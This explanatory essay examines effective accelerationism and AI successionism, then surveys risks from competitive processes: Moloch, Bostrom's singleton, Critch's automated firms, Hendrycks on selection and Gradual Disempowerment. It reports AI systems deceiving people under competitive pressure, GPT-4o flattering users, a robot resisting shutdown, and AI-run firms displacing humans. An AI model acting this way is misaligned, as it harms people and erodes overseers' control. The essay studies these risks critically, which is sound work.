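Lumpenspace expected competition between machines to favour those that value intelligence. Effective accelerationists make a broader claim, that physics has favoured intelligence since before there was life. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, their movement, e/acc for short, began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced it. The account belongs to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. That July, he and a pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord, published their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

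### The statement of principles

The argument relies on the difference between energy that can do work and energy that cannot. A cup of hot coffee in a cold room could in principle drive an engine. Once the coffee has cooled, its energy is still in the room, but it has spread so evenly that no engine can use it. Physicists call the usable energy *free energy* and the process of using it up *dissipation*. Dissipation increases *entropy*, which roughly measures how many arrangements of atoms would look the same to an observer.

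Jezos and bayeslord wrote their principles as a list of loose notes, which amount to six steps:

1. Matter that keeps receiving energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn more of it into entropy. They call this *dissipative adaptation* and credit it to the American physicist Jeremy England.
2. Living things are matter of this kind. They multiply because more bodies use up free energy faster.
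3. Intelligence does the same on a shorter timescale, by finding patterns that help an organism acquire resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is also a form of intelligence, an idea the notes credit to Land.
5. The universe therefore favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, which will eventually have to move beyond biological bodies.
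6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up, mainly by leaving markets free.

Steps 2 to 4 mostly describe familiar things again in terms of energy. A bakery turns free energy into waste heat, but nobody can predict from that which bakeries will survive. The argument therefore depends on the physics in the first step and the value judgement in the last.

### England's inequality

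England's best-known result starts from the difference between reversible and irreversible processes. A ball rolling across a billiard table slows down because friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. For the reverse to happen, the atoms in the cloth would all have to push the ball at the right moment. The laws of motion allow this, but it is extremely unlikely. The more entropy a process creates, the less likely its reverse becomes.

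England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this to anything that copies itself. In a short time, a replicator has some chance of making a copy, and a new copy has some chance of falling back into its ingredients. England showed that the ratio of these chances sets a minimum on the entropy that copying creates:

βΔ*q* + Δ*s*<sub>int</sub> ≥ ln(*g*/δ)

- *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
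- δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from.
- Δ*q* is the average heat that making one copy releases into the surroundings.
- β is 1 divided by the temperature, in units that convert heat into entropy.
- Δ*s*<sub>int</sub> is the internal entropy change, meaning the change in the entropy of the replicator and its ingredients when one copy forms.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

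The left side is the total entropy created per copy. Its minimum is ln 1, or zero, if copying and reversal are equally common, 4.6 if copying is 100 times as common as reversal, and 9.2 if it is 10,000 times as common.

England's main example was a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that researchers had built to copy itself. It doubles in number about once an hour. England based the decay rate on how long water takes to break the bond formed in copying. That bond has a half-life of about four years, or 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5. Multiplying this by 0.6 converts it to kilocalories per mole at around room temperature and gives a little over 6, though England gave the figure as 7. He assumed that the internal entropy change was negligible, so the reaction had to release at least this much heat. It releases about 10 kilocalories per mole, which is not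 much more than the minimum.

DNA breaks down in water far more slowly, with a half-life of about 30 million years. The same calculation gives a minimum of 16 kilocalories, more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself once an hour this way. Many biologists believe the first self-copying molecules were RNA, and England thought this limit on DNA might help explain why.

The inequality gives the minimum energy that a replicator must dissipate to copy itself. It does not imply that replicators dissipate as much as they can, just as the minimum fuel needed to fly from Madrid to Rome does not imply that airlines try to burn as much as possible.

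One passage in the paper comes closer to the e/acc view. England noted that if two replicators are equally durable and have the same internal entropy change, the one that releases more heat can potentially grow faster. But releasing more heat only raises the maximum possible growth rate, and a replicator can release heat without growing at all. The maximum also depends on durability. Suppose two replicators have the same internal entropy change, but one makes 2 copies a day and reverts at a rate of 1 a day, while the other makes 200 and reverts at a rate of 100. Both have a ratio of 2 and so the same minimum heat release per copy, but the second has a net growth rate 100 times as high. England concluded that replicators can gain an advantage by being simpler and falling apart sooner, which gives little support to the idea of a physical law favouring great civilisations.

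Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that even the minimum is not the universal law readers took it for. The inequality compares copying with its exact reverse, but damage by water does not turn RNA back into its original ingredients. The true reverse uses up pyrophosphate, a by-product of the copying reaction. England had assumed that this was slower than damage by water, but that depends on the conditions. Where pyrophosphate is plentiful, the true reverse can take about a minute for each unit of the RNA chain, compared with four years for damage by water.

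Kolchinsky also showed that a replicator cannot both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per molecule. In copying, one molecule helps turn ingredients into another molecule like it. In the exact reverse, one molecule helps turn another back into ingredients, so two molecules have to meet. If the population doubles, such meetings become four times as common, so the rate of reversion per molecule doubles.

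Real organisms usually die instead of reverting. About 5 in every 10,000 *E. coli* bacteria die per generation, and putting that figure into the inequality gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6. England had estimated that a dividing bacterium creates about 330 billion in the same units, which is so far above the minimum that the inequality explains almost nothing about how bacteria grow.

This criticism does not affect the underlying link between heat and irreversibility, which Kolchinsky also used. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's version of that link without assuming, as he did, that the motion is random.

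### Dissipative adaptation and its tests

Jezos and bayeslord cite a later hypothesis of England's about matter that an outside force keeps pushing. Beads on a shaken tray, with hollows separated by ridges, illustrate the idea. A bead that picks up enough energy from the shaking crosses a ridge, then loses the energy as heat when it lands. If it rarely picks up that much energy in its new hollow, it stays there. Beads therefore collect in hollows that they could reach only by absorbing energy and cannot easily leave. According to *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026), the longest-lasting states are those with a history of absorbing work and releasing it as heat.

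That history explains how the beads reached the hollow. Once there, they may lie nearly still and absorb very little energy. The e/acc prediction that matter will keep capturing more energy therefore does not follow.

Dissipation is also only one influence among several. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but points out that the equation for which of two states is likelier has four terms. They concern how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, how much energy it dissipates on average, and how consistently it does so. States reached by dissipating more energy are favoured only if the other terms are equal, and nobody can calculate those terms for anything as complicated as a planet.

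The essay gives the example of a tree and its soil, sealed so that only light and heat can get in or out. The tree turns sunlight into sugar, uses the sugar, and gives off heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight warms the soil directly and about as much heat leaves. Mercury, where nothing lives, turns roughly as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does. The theory also assumes a system driven from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing drives the universe as a whole. So even if the hypothesis is right, it cannot show that the universe has a will.

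Researchers have tested related ideas mainly in simulations and small artificial systems. In simulations published in 2017, England and the physicist Jordan Horowitz found that some random mixtures of reacting chemicals settled into states that drew an unusually large amount of energy from an outside source, while others settled close to equilibrium. In 2021, England and colleagues described small robots that flapped their arms and could move only by pushing one another. When confined in a ring, the robots fell into repeating patterns of movement. The patterns that lasted were those in which the flapping caused the least random jostling, not those that used the most energy. These results support the idea that driven matter can organise itself, but they do not show that it tends towards intelligence.

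Step 1 resembles a different idea, the principle of *maximum entropy production*, according to which systems far from equilibrium create entropy as fast as possible. Physicists have applied it to problems such as fluid flow. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) reports that some researchers have published counterexamples, which the principle's supporters dismiss as outside its range. Any version of the principle must also specify whether it refers to the entropy of the organised system, its energy source, or both together. An e/acc supporter who relied on this principle would have to settle a dispute that is still open among physicists.

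Even without the theorems, history gives supporters some reason to expect more growth, because cells, animals and then industrial societies used more and more energy. But life on Earth was microscopic for most of its history, and most living things still are. The historical trend does not support the "exponential" preference that Jezos and bayeslord claimed to derive from physics.

### The case for variety

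The statement's argument for free markets relies on another borrowed theorem, from the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In the theorem's simplest form, a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose half of an industry consists of firms growing at 2 per cent a year and half of firms growing at 8 per cent. The faster firms gain market share, so the average growth rate rises from 5 per cent, at first by 0.09 percentage points a year. If the two rates were 0 and 10 per cent, it would rise by 0.25 points a year. Jezos and bayeslord infer that regulators who reduce variety slow adaptation. They add, much as Berger did, that planners cannot understand a complex society well enough to steer it.

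But fitness in this calculation means only growth, so a company that sells an addictive product may be among the fittest. Selection also reduces variety as slower-growing firms disappear, so a government that wanted to preserve it might have to break up the winners. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a failed experiment harms only whoever tried it. If one firm's mistake could kill everyone, more variety would make such a mistake more likely.

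### From what the process favours to what is good

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour intelligent machines, it would not follow that people should help to build them. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, raised a similar objection to drawing moral conclusions from evolution.

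Huxley answered people who took evolution as a moral guide by arguing that cruelty evolved just as kindness did, so thieves follow nature as much as generous people do. He also warned against treating "fittest" as praise, since the fittest plants might be lichens if the northern hemisphere grew colder. He thought societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. He later compared civilisation to a garden, where the gardener protects plants that weeds would crowd out.

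A reader of the e/acc statement made much the same point with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that it is the will of the universe for her body to return its nutrients to the soil. He may be right about the nutrients, but that gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

Supporters of e/acc sometimes reply that resisting the universe is futile, but the laws of thermodynamics are consistent with every choice people can actually make, so they give no reason to prefer one over another. A country that banned advanced AI would break none of these laws. Similarly, gravity limits how a parachutist can come down but doesn't determine whether she lands safely.

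Huxley's argument is weak where it treats morality as opposed to nature, because human beings and their moral feelings are also products of evolution, as he admitted in a note to the lecture. An accelerationist can correctly say that Huxley had no neutral standpoint from which to resist nature. But this doesn't help e/acc, because if resistance is as natural as growth, we can't choose between them by asking which is natural.

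The better reply in Jezos and bayeslord's statement is that a civilisation that tries to stay as it is invites disaster, and that most free energy lies beyond the Earth. This argument doesn't need to derive values from physics, because nearly everyone already wants civilisation to survive. A society with more knowledge and energy may well be better at stopping asteroids and epidemics. But if survival is the goal, growth is only a means to it, and people should judge each technology by whether it makes survival more likely. A technology that brought great wealth and a large risk of extinction could fail that test. Jezos and bayeslord also present only two options, unlimited acceleration and standing still, although a society can develop vaccines quickly and weapons slowly.

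### Andreessen's argument from human welfare

The investor Marc Andreessen supports similar policies for different reasons. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) names Jezos, bayeslord and Land among its "patron saints", but its main argument is that technology makes people's lives better. He thinks growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no limit. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents, so slowing it down would cause deaths, and he calls preventing such an AI from existing "a form of murder".

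This argument avoids Huxley's objection because Andreessen starts from human welfare, which most of his opponents also value. But he would have to change his mind if the facts showed that delay was better for welfare. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying medical AI by a year would lead to a million more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if safety work during that year reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. So a concern for welfare favours speed only if the danger is very small or extra time does little to reduce it.

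Andreessen does think the danger is very small. In an essay published a few months earlier, he argued that AI has no goals and will not want to kill anyone, because it is not alive. This argument does not answer the agent view, because Omohundro's chess-playing robot had a reason to resist being switched off even though it was not alive and felt nothing.

The process view also gives reason to doubt his claim that markets serve people. Nordhaus studied an economy in which people earned wages and bought most of what companies made. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could end that arrangement, and Nordhaus's figures would not show what happened afterwards. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object less to effective accelerationists' faith in technology than to their faith in markets to guide it. They argue that AI developed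 in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth at people's expense. That does not necessarily follow, since a company can train a model to refuse profitable requests, though competition could make that expensive.

The difference between Andreessen and Verdon would matter if an economy of machines grew quickly while people became poorer. That would be a failure by Andreessen's standard but could be a success by the standard of the 2022 statement.

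### Whether AI may rightly succeed humanity

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* disclaims any "particular allegiance" to biological life and compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. It adds that if earlier species had feared their successors, humans would never have existed. But this does not show that the fear would have been mistaken. A Neanderthal who foresaw the end of her people would have had good reason to object, even if the people who came later were glad to be alive.

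Critics also worry that machines might replace people without being conscious, leaving nobody to enjoy anything. Jezos and bayeslord answer that unconscious intelligences would lose to conscious ones, which they expect to be more capable. They give no evidence for this, and England's physics does not cover consciousness. Plants make up most of Earth's living matter by weight, so success in nature does not seem to require much consciousness.

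Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known defender of succession among AI researchers. In a 2023 talk, he quoted Hans Moravec's description of intelligent machines as "mind children", humanity's descendants in a more powerful form. *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), an essay by the economist Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, reproduces the passage and calls the talk "somewhat ominous".

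Sutton gave a fuller argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no single authority runs the world or could decide this for everyone. In his view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and they will not stop at the human level. He also argued that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to technologically enhanced people.

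Each step is plausible, but the last is uncertain. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but the cleverest people seldom run countries, because power also depends on wealth, law and allies. The argument is also only a prediction, so Sutton argued separately that succession would be good. He said that the universe is moving from things that replicate, such as plants and people, to things that are designed, and that people can choose to be proud of their part in this. He compared AI systems to children, whom parents should teach good values without trying to control their whole lives.

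The comparison with children supports raising AI systems carefully and perhaps giving them some freedom, but not letting them displace living people. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but not that their children may kill them for their property. They would also have mixed feelings about descendants who were brilliant and cruel.

A stronger case for succession would start from the idea that species does not matter morally in itself. If machines could be happier, kinder and wiser than people, a future full of them might contain more of what makes life good. Accepting this does not require accepting replacement. A family that would enjoy a flat more than its present tenants has no right to evict them. Such machines could also exist alongside people, unless the two would inevitably fight over the same resources. Nor does this case justify succession by machines that merely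 grow quickly, or that merely think well, which is all Land required.

In his 2025 essay "The Memetics of AI Successionism", Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why beliefs like these spread. He started from a conflict that many people feel. An engineer may think that she is a good person, that her work is exciting, and that it might contribute to human extinction. She could quit, persuade herself that the danger is small, or come to believe that replacing humanity would be a noble achievement. This last belief would let her keep both her job and her good opinion of herself. Kulveit expected ideas that ease such discomfort to spread whether or not they are true.

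This explanation does not refute the belief. Someone may accept that smoking is harmful only because he dislikes the smell, and smoking is still harmful. Fear of AI could also have flattering causes, such as a wish to think that humans are irreplaceable. But if engineers would find succession attractive even with bad arguments for it, its popularity among them is not evidence for it. Researchers could test the explanation by asking people about succession before they join an AI company and again a few years later.

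### Acceleration with a chosen direction

Hammond shares much of the e/acc picture. He thinks that physics helps explain how complex systems arise and that technological growth protects societies from decay. But he rejects inferring values from physical facts, and the physics is why he takes the risk of extinction seriously. He imagines AI systems turning the solar system into one intricate crystal. That arrangement of matter would be extraordinarily improbable, but it would be good only if somebody had a use for it, because whether energy does useful work depends on whose purposes it serves.

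Hammond expects AI to change society as freezing changes water, through many small changes that spread and join up. He compares this to farming, which ended most hunter-gatherer societies although no farmer planned it. But the result of such a change can be partly open. When hot iron cools below about 770 degrees Celsius, its atoms line up into magnetic regions, and a weak magnet nearby can determine which way they point. Hammond similarly hopes that people acting together can influence which kind of society emerges. The comparison with physics shows that one can believe a process is self-organising without believing that it has only one possible outcome. It is not evidence that people can influence the outcome, since nobody has found the equivalent of a weak magnet for a civilisation.

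Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more specific about what to accelerate. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he introduced *d/acc*, where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, without giving one government or company control over everyone else. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, provably secure software, and tools that help readers spot false claims.

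Markets may produce too few defensive technologies. A railway company that cleans the air in its stations prevents infections among people who will never pay it, so it has too little reason to buy the equipment. Buterin therefore rejects the e/acc view that a free market will find the best use for each technology. Some private money has gone into defensive technologies anyway. A start-up programme advertised with his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast offered founders twelve weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

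Buterin debated Verdon in 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded. The episode notes describe d/acc as a more careful acceleration that tries to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. These aims can conflict. If many people can run a powerful AI model on their own computers, no government can easily use it to dominate them, but nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

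Technologies are also hard to sort into defensive and offensive ones. A program that finds security flaws helps defenders if they can repair the flaws first, and attackers if they cannot. A superintelligent system might get around every defence people had prepared. Buterin has accepted part of this objection. In a 2025 essay, he suggested building large AI chips so that they stop working unless international bodies approve them each week. In an emergency, these bodies could then cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. He considered this a last resort, for use only if legal liability seemed insufficient. It would need the kind of central switch that d/acc is otherwise meant to avoid.

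## Risk from processes that no agent controls

Buterin ran into a difficulty that Bostrom had set out in 2004 and that the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had made widely known in 2014. Independent competitors may push one another into disaster, but an authority strong enough to stop them could be a disaster too. Bostrom and Alexander agreed with Land that competition can take the world somewhere none of the competitors would choose, but they wanted to prevent this, while Land welcomed it.

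Only some of these warnings come out of Land's work. Alexander argued with Land and other neoreactionaries, and a later essay about Pythia, the superintelligent oracle in Land's posts, starts from his work. Bostrom began from evolutionary theory. Critch's list of predecessors in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes Alexander and the sociologist Charles Perrow but not Land. Dan Hendrycks relied mainly on biology, and Kulveit and colleagues on economics and politics.

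### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" in July 2014. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice children, and in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* he stands for whatever in modern civilisation devours people. Alexander argued that a system can persist even though everyone in it hates it and nobody in particular keeps it going, because each person is responding to incentives that the others create.

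In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves 300 dollars and loses 1 to his own waste, so he earns 999 dollars while the others earn 699. The others have the same incentive, because an owner who switches a filter off gains 299 dollars however many are still running. If they all do so, they earn nothing again, although each would prefer the 700 dollars and the clean lake.

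Alexander thought that wherever people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else, those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. In the end nobody has an advantage, and what they sacrificed is gone. He found this pattern in arms races and in governments that cut taxes to attract business from one another. He thought it had not yet ruined everything partly because competitors run into physical limits and partly because people sometimes manage to coordinate. He expected technology to remove many of those limits, for example by letting employers replace workers who have to sleep with machines that don't.

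Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and suggests that the result would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. In the fish farm example, that much goodwill would not keep the filters running, but it might help to enforce a rule that does. An owner who switches off his filter gains 299 dollars and costs the other 999 owners a dollar each. If he valued their money at 5 cents on the dollar, he would count their loss as about 50 dollars and still switch it off. He would have to value their money at about 30 cents on the dollar to leave it on. A fine of 300 dollars a month would keep every filter running, and even selfish owners could vote for it, since it would raise their earnings from nothing to 700 dollars. A little goodwill might then be enough to make them report cheats.

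Alexander's name for the problem, Moloch, has also drawn criticism. *Eldritch Analogies*, a page about naming impersonal forces after gods, lists Moloch alongside Azathoth, which stands for evolution. In the dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, the speakers imagine blaming the world's problems on a god called Mot, who stands for a lack of technology. They agree that this would be silly, because the only thing holding science back is its difficulty. One of them then asks why the same objection doesn't apply to Moloch, who stands for a lack of coordination. It does apply to the name, which makes a missing agreement sound like an enemy, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the fish farms.

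### Alexander's reply to Land

Land used a god called Gnon to represent the reality that societies eventually suffer for ignoring. The name is the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" spelled backwards. As Alexander understood him, Land wanted societies to conform to Gnon because he thought those that didn't would decline and fall.

Alexander replied that Gnon and Moloch are the same thing. He agreed that those who defy competition lose out, but he saw no reason to support it, because it can reward people for sacrificing anything they care about. If an owner conforms by switching off his filter, the lake still gets polluted and his farm may still fail.

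Other neoreactionaries hoped that a strict, well-run state could shelter its people from competition. Alexander called this a walled garden and doubted that it would last, because people outside would keep competing. Sooner or later they would have better weapons, cheaper goods or more powerful AI. The state could then compete, lose, or spend more and more on keeping them out.

Alexander concluded that somebody would have to end the competition everywhere. When a neoreactionary blogger accused people like him of wanting to rule the universe, he admitted that he wanted "humans, or something that respects humans" to rule it, though not himself personally. He thought that a machine able to improve itself might get so far ahead that it could permanently suppress every rival. If it shared human values, it could act as a gardener, and art, love and science would no longer need to give a competitive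 advantage to survive.

This solution to the process view's problem depends on first solving the agent view's problem. The gardener would need the right goals from the beginning, because nobody would be strong enough to correct it afterwards. Alexander's argument also gives every group of programmers that trusts its own values a reason to race the others, so that its own machine wins. Such a race would be another case of the problem he described.

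### Bostrom on evolution and the singleton

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion more cautiously in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued against the belief that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life, and described two futures in which it produces less valuable ones.

In Bostrom's first future, people copy their minds onto computers and then replace parts of their thinking with specialised programs, each of which makes them more productive. The result is a thriving economy of very capable systems, none of them conscious. In the second future, the workers stay conscious, but those who spend any time on jokes, music or friendship lose ground to those who only work. Bostrom considered the objection that such pastimes are useful because they show off a person's abilities, as a peacock's tail shows off its health. He answered that future minds might have more efficient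 ways to prove what they can do, such as letting an employer inspect them.

Bostrom distinguished between losing a share of the world's wealth and becoming worse off. A musician whose share falls from a millionth to a billionth may still be richer than before if the total has grown enough. She is in danger only if the owners of the rest can take her property or outbid her for something she needs, such as land. Whether selection is harmful therefore depends heavily on who enforces the law.

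Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a singleton, a single order that governs the whole world, could reliably protect people who make music as well as work. A country could tax those who only work and expand, or subsidise those who also make music, but it would then grow more slowly than a country that did neither, so the policy would work only if it applied everywhere. The singleton could be a dictator or a machine, but it could also be a democratic world government, or even a set of moral rules that everyone enforced.

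Bostrom (2006) wrote in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that are otherwise unsolvable. A bad one could be worse than any government in history. People have escaped dictatorships by crossing borders, and foreign armies have overthrown some of them. Under a singleton, there would be no border to cross and no foreign army to intervene. The absence of outside powers, which lets a singleton end harmful competition, would also remove the usual remedies if the singleton itself turned out to be harmful.

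Trying to establish a singleton would also be dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and expect them to sabotage the rival's AI projects by hacking them or even attacking data centres. They think the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading powers, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation does, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, rivalry can slow AI development as well as speed it up, even without a singleton.

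### Critch's automated companies

Critch's stories show how such a process might look from the inside. In them, companies adopt management software to keep up with their competitors, until the most automated firms, in industries such as construction and electricity, trade mainly with one another. Within a few years, these firms have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and are selling people goods at very low prices.

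The low prices make the firms hard to challenge in court. American courts judge competition cases mostly by whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are doing very well. In a faster version of the story, automated organisations give away houses and cars, partly so that the recipients will not support regulation. By the time people are sure that the firms no longer serve them, they cannot live without what the firms produce. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, all of which machines can do without.

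In these stories, removing one participant doesn't change the outcome because another takes over its role. If a court closed one software company, its customers would buy from another that used the same algorithm. If one manufacturer refused to automate, its orders would go to automated competitors. In one version, countries that relax their rules to attract the automated firms see their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, says that roles in a market explain such outcomes better than particular firms do. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether the industry has captured its regulators.

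This reasoning fails where nobody can take over the role. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If it stopped, other firms would probably need years to replace it. Whether a process depends on who carries it out can therefore differ from step to step. In AI development, thousands of firms can write software that uses an AI model, but very few can make the most advanced chips.

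Critch did not think all such processes are bad. He supported a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield to let private regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI, which would put competitive pressure to better use. He also remarked that persuading a whole group to skip a restaurant is sometimes easier than persuading one member, who would have to break with the others. Likewise, a company might accept a rule for its whole industry that it would never adopt alone.

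Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the story doesn't explain how shareholders would lose if every firm's AI system were loyal to them. A loyal system could automate everything, trade as fast as any rival, and hand over the proceeds later. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as it had to secure electricity for its factories. He suspected that the machines in the story were in fact disloyal, in which case the story belongs to the agent view.

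Critch answered with the example of a board of directors that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. Rival firms drop such meetings and move faster, so the board drops them too. The AI may warn the directors that it will understand their wishes less well, but they tell it to carry on, and it obeys. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because competition law makes firms wary of agreements with rivals.

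Critch also argued that a machine's loyalty is a matter of degree. If errors build up, a machine that preserves 99.99 per cent of what its owners want at each step will preserve almost nothing after a million steps. But errors build up only if nobody corrects them, so the meetings matter more than the exact percentage. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, suggested that loyal machines could solve the problem by working out the agreement their owners had failed to reach. That might work if the owners asked for it before they gave up the meetings.

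Christiano's objection is strong, and Critch only partly answers it. He explains how owners might lose control of loyal machines through their own choices, but not why they would fail to take back control when food ran short. However, Christiano's account describes how shareholders would be protected, and many people own no shares.

### Whether AI models evolve

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the biological version of the argument in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, retention (later members of a population resemble their ancestors) and differences in fitness. Butler's machines met much the same conditions.

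Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and that companies and armies under pressure will favour systems that take over human work, deceive people when it is useful, and gain power. He also thought that the usual reasons for kindness in nature would be weak between AI systems and people, because they are not relatives and people may eventually have little to offer in return.

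Today's AI models meet some of the conditions for selection more fully than others. They vary, but millions of people use identical copies of the same few models, so there are far fewer variants than copies. Much is retained from one model to the next, because developers reuse code and data and train new models on the output of older ones. Fitness differs too, because companies develop popular models further and withdraw unpopular ones. So selection takes place, but among few important variants and over few generations. Most changes between models come from engineers trying to make particular improvements. Selection would matter more if AI systems designed and launched their successors in large numbers.

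The conditions also leave open which traits selection favours. At present people do the choosing, as dog breeders do, but they can choose badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users and praised poor ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company had trained it partly on whether users gave its answers a thumbs up, and later said that this had probably contributed to the problem. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, but many users protested and the company brought it back for paying customers. A model that people grow attached to therefore has something like a survival advantage, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

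In "Moloch's Bargain" (October 2025), El and Zou tested this kind of pressure by training small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even though the models had been instructed to be truthful. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traces the paper's name to Alexander and argues that the forces he described in human groups apply to AI agents in exactly the same way.

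The audiences in this experiment were language models playing people, so real customers might be harder to fool or might punish a seller they caught lying. The developers of a commercial product could train it to avoid falsehoods at the same time. That would lose them some sales, which again raises Alexander's question of whether they would accept that loss while their rivals did not.

Hendrycks proposed giving AI systems better goals, building in safeguards, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. Such institutions would change which systems have an advantage, just as a fine for switching off filters changes which fish farms prosper. Natural selection favours whatever does well under the existing rules, and people still make many of those rules, so his argument supports regulation more than despair.

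### How institutions come to need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. These institutions do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy and complain, and partly because the institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will end this dependence.

- *The economy.* Firms need workers, so they have to pay wages, and people spend the wages on what they want. If machines did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of income, and firms would have less reason to make things for them.
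- *Culture.* Ideas have always needed people to remember them and pass them on, so an idea that destroyed all its believers would die with them. AI systems can now write stories, argue about politics and keep people company. Ideas could then spread among machines whether or not they did people any good.
- *The state.* Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Dictators have fallen when troops refused to fire on a crowd. A government that collected its taxes from data centres and policed the streets with machines would have much less to fear from its citizens.

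Governments funded mainly by oil give some idea of what might follow. Many of them depend little on taxes and are not very responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its case suggests that institutions people build before they lose economic leverage can survive the loss, though it doesn't guarantee this.

People usually repair a failure in one part of society by using their power in another. When factory owners in nineteenth-century Britain made children work twelve hours a day, reformers turned public opinion against them and Parliament passed laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's power in all parts of society together, even if no machine ever disobeys anyone. Suppose that AI halves what people in a country earn. People can then give less to political parties and newspapers, while the companies that own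 the machines can give more. Parties become less willing to tax the machines, so firms replace more workers. Meanwhile, the same companies own the AI systems that people turn to for news and advice.

One objection is that families could live well without working if they owned shares in automated firms. Most families own too little for that, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest a wealth tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI causes mass unemployment. The payments would keep people in the market as customers, but people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes to keep paying them. Owners would similarly depend on courts to enforce their property rights.

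A better objection is that pensioners do little paid work, yet in many countries they are a powerful group whose incomes governments protect. People can therefore keep political influence after they stop being productive. Pensioners do so partly by voting, and machines would not take away their vote. But they also have children who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. In a country where nobody worked, people would have no such group to support them, so the example is only partly reassuring.

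Christiano's objection to Critch also applies here. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could tell them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This is probably the best hope within the theory. The advisers would need to be about as capable as the systems used by companies and governments, which can afford far more computing power, and people would need to act on the advice while their votes and savings still gave them influence.

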